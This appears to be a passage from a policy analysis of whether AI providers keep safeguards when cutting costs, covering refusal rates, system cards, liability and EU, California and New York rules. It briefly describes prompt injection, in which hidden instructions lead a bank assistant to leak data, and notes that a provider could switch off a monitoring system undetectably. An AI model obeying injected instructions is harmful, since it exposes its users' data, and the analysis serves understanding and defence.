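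The people most likely to notice weaker refusals are those who want harmful help, and they won't complain. The harm from a scam message or a weapon recipe falls mostly on people who aren't customers. In the earlier condition for honesty, *S* < *d* × *V*, the chance of detection (*d*) and the profit at stake (*V*) are therefore both smaller when a provider saves on safety than when it saves on capability. Kadadekar's nine cases show that refusals can fall sharply while a quality score stays flat, but they come from small models and don't show that any provider has exploited this.

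The argument is weaker where the buyer is the victim. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. A bank's assistant might obey them and leak the bank's data, so businesses have good reason to test for this. In OpenAI's tests of such attacks on searches and tool calls, Sol resisted 91.0%, Terra 94.6% and Luna 89.7%. Large buyers can also compare refusals before and after a suspected change, since detecting a fall from 90% to 78% takes only about 140 harmful requests each time. But a company that tests a model only once, before launching its own product, will miss a later change.

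Liability can also make developers careful. A week before OpenAI announced its routing of sensitive conversations, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over his use of ChatGPT. OpenAI said the work was already under way, so the suit may not have caused the change. Such claims still put more pressure on a large company with a known address than on an anonymous reseller, which can largely ignore them.

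Customers do notice safeguards when a model refuses a harmless request. According to the July card, Sol's safeguards can inconvenience these users, who can retry the request on a less capable model. Their complaints give providers a reason to loosen safeguards, and customers might even praise a provider that cut them. OpenAI nevertheless reported that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. At least one large developer was therefore adding restrictions that some customers dislike, and the visibility argument applies better to small hosts and resellers.

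Tests of a model's identity check for any change in its answers, so they can detect lost safeguards that no one has noticed. Zhu and colleagues' test was better at detecting a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules than at detecting 4-bit weights. It can't detect that a provider has switched off a separate monitoring system, because the model's own answers stay the same.

### One system card, several configurations

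A system card reports tests of particular versions under particular settings. OpenAI's August card is unusually clear about this. It labels the versions of Sol and Luna by month and says that ChatGPT was getting the August versions while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July ones. Readers can therefore tell which results apply to which product, even though both versions of Sol have the same name.

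The card also reports that, in simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the August Sol's answers broke the rules, compared with 3.3% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant, but saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model on real users, and promised to keep monitoring. OpenAI had reason to play down the result, and without the card users would have had almost no chance of discovering the difference.

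The disallowed-content and jailbreak tests measure the model by itself, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in use. The real service should normally be safer, but the scores would stay the same if a provider removed those safeguards. Few buyers of open-weight models have safety results for the copy their host runs, though Reflection publishes results for each precision it releases.

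### Duties when a deployed model changes

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that requires developers to update their reports to regulators when a change materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The code focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, so a rise in stereotypes would probably not trigger an update.

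Hosts that compress someone else's model mostly fall outside these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Calibrating Beam's 4-bit release took about 48 chip-hours (six hours on eight chips), while one stage of Beam's training took about 7 million chip-hours (four weeks on about 10,500 chips).

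The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, apply to the whole system. They require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change that affects compliance. A company that sells hiring software could comply only if its model supplier told it about such a change.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers decide what counts as substantial and must explain how, so they have considerable discretion over whether reduced precision or shorter reasoning qualifies. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Another California law requires companion chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing content that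 encourages suicide or self-harm. That duty applies to the service whichever model is answering, so a company can't avoid it by switching to a cheaper one.
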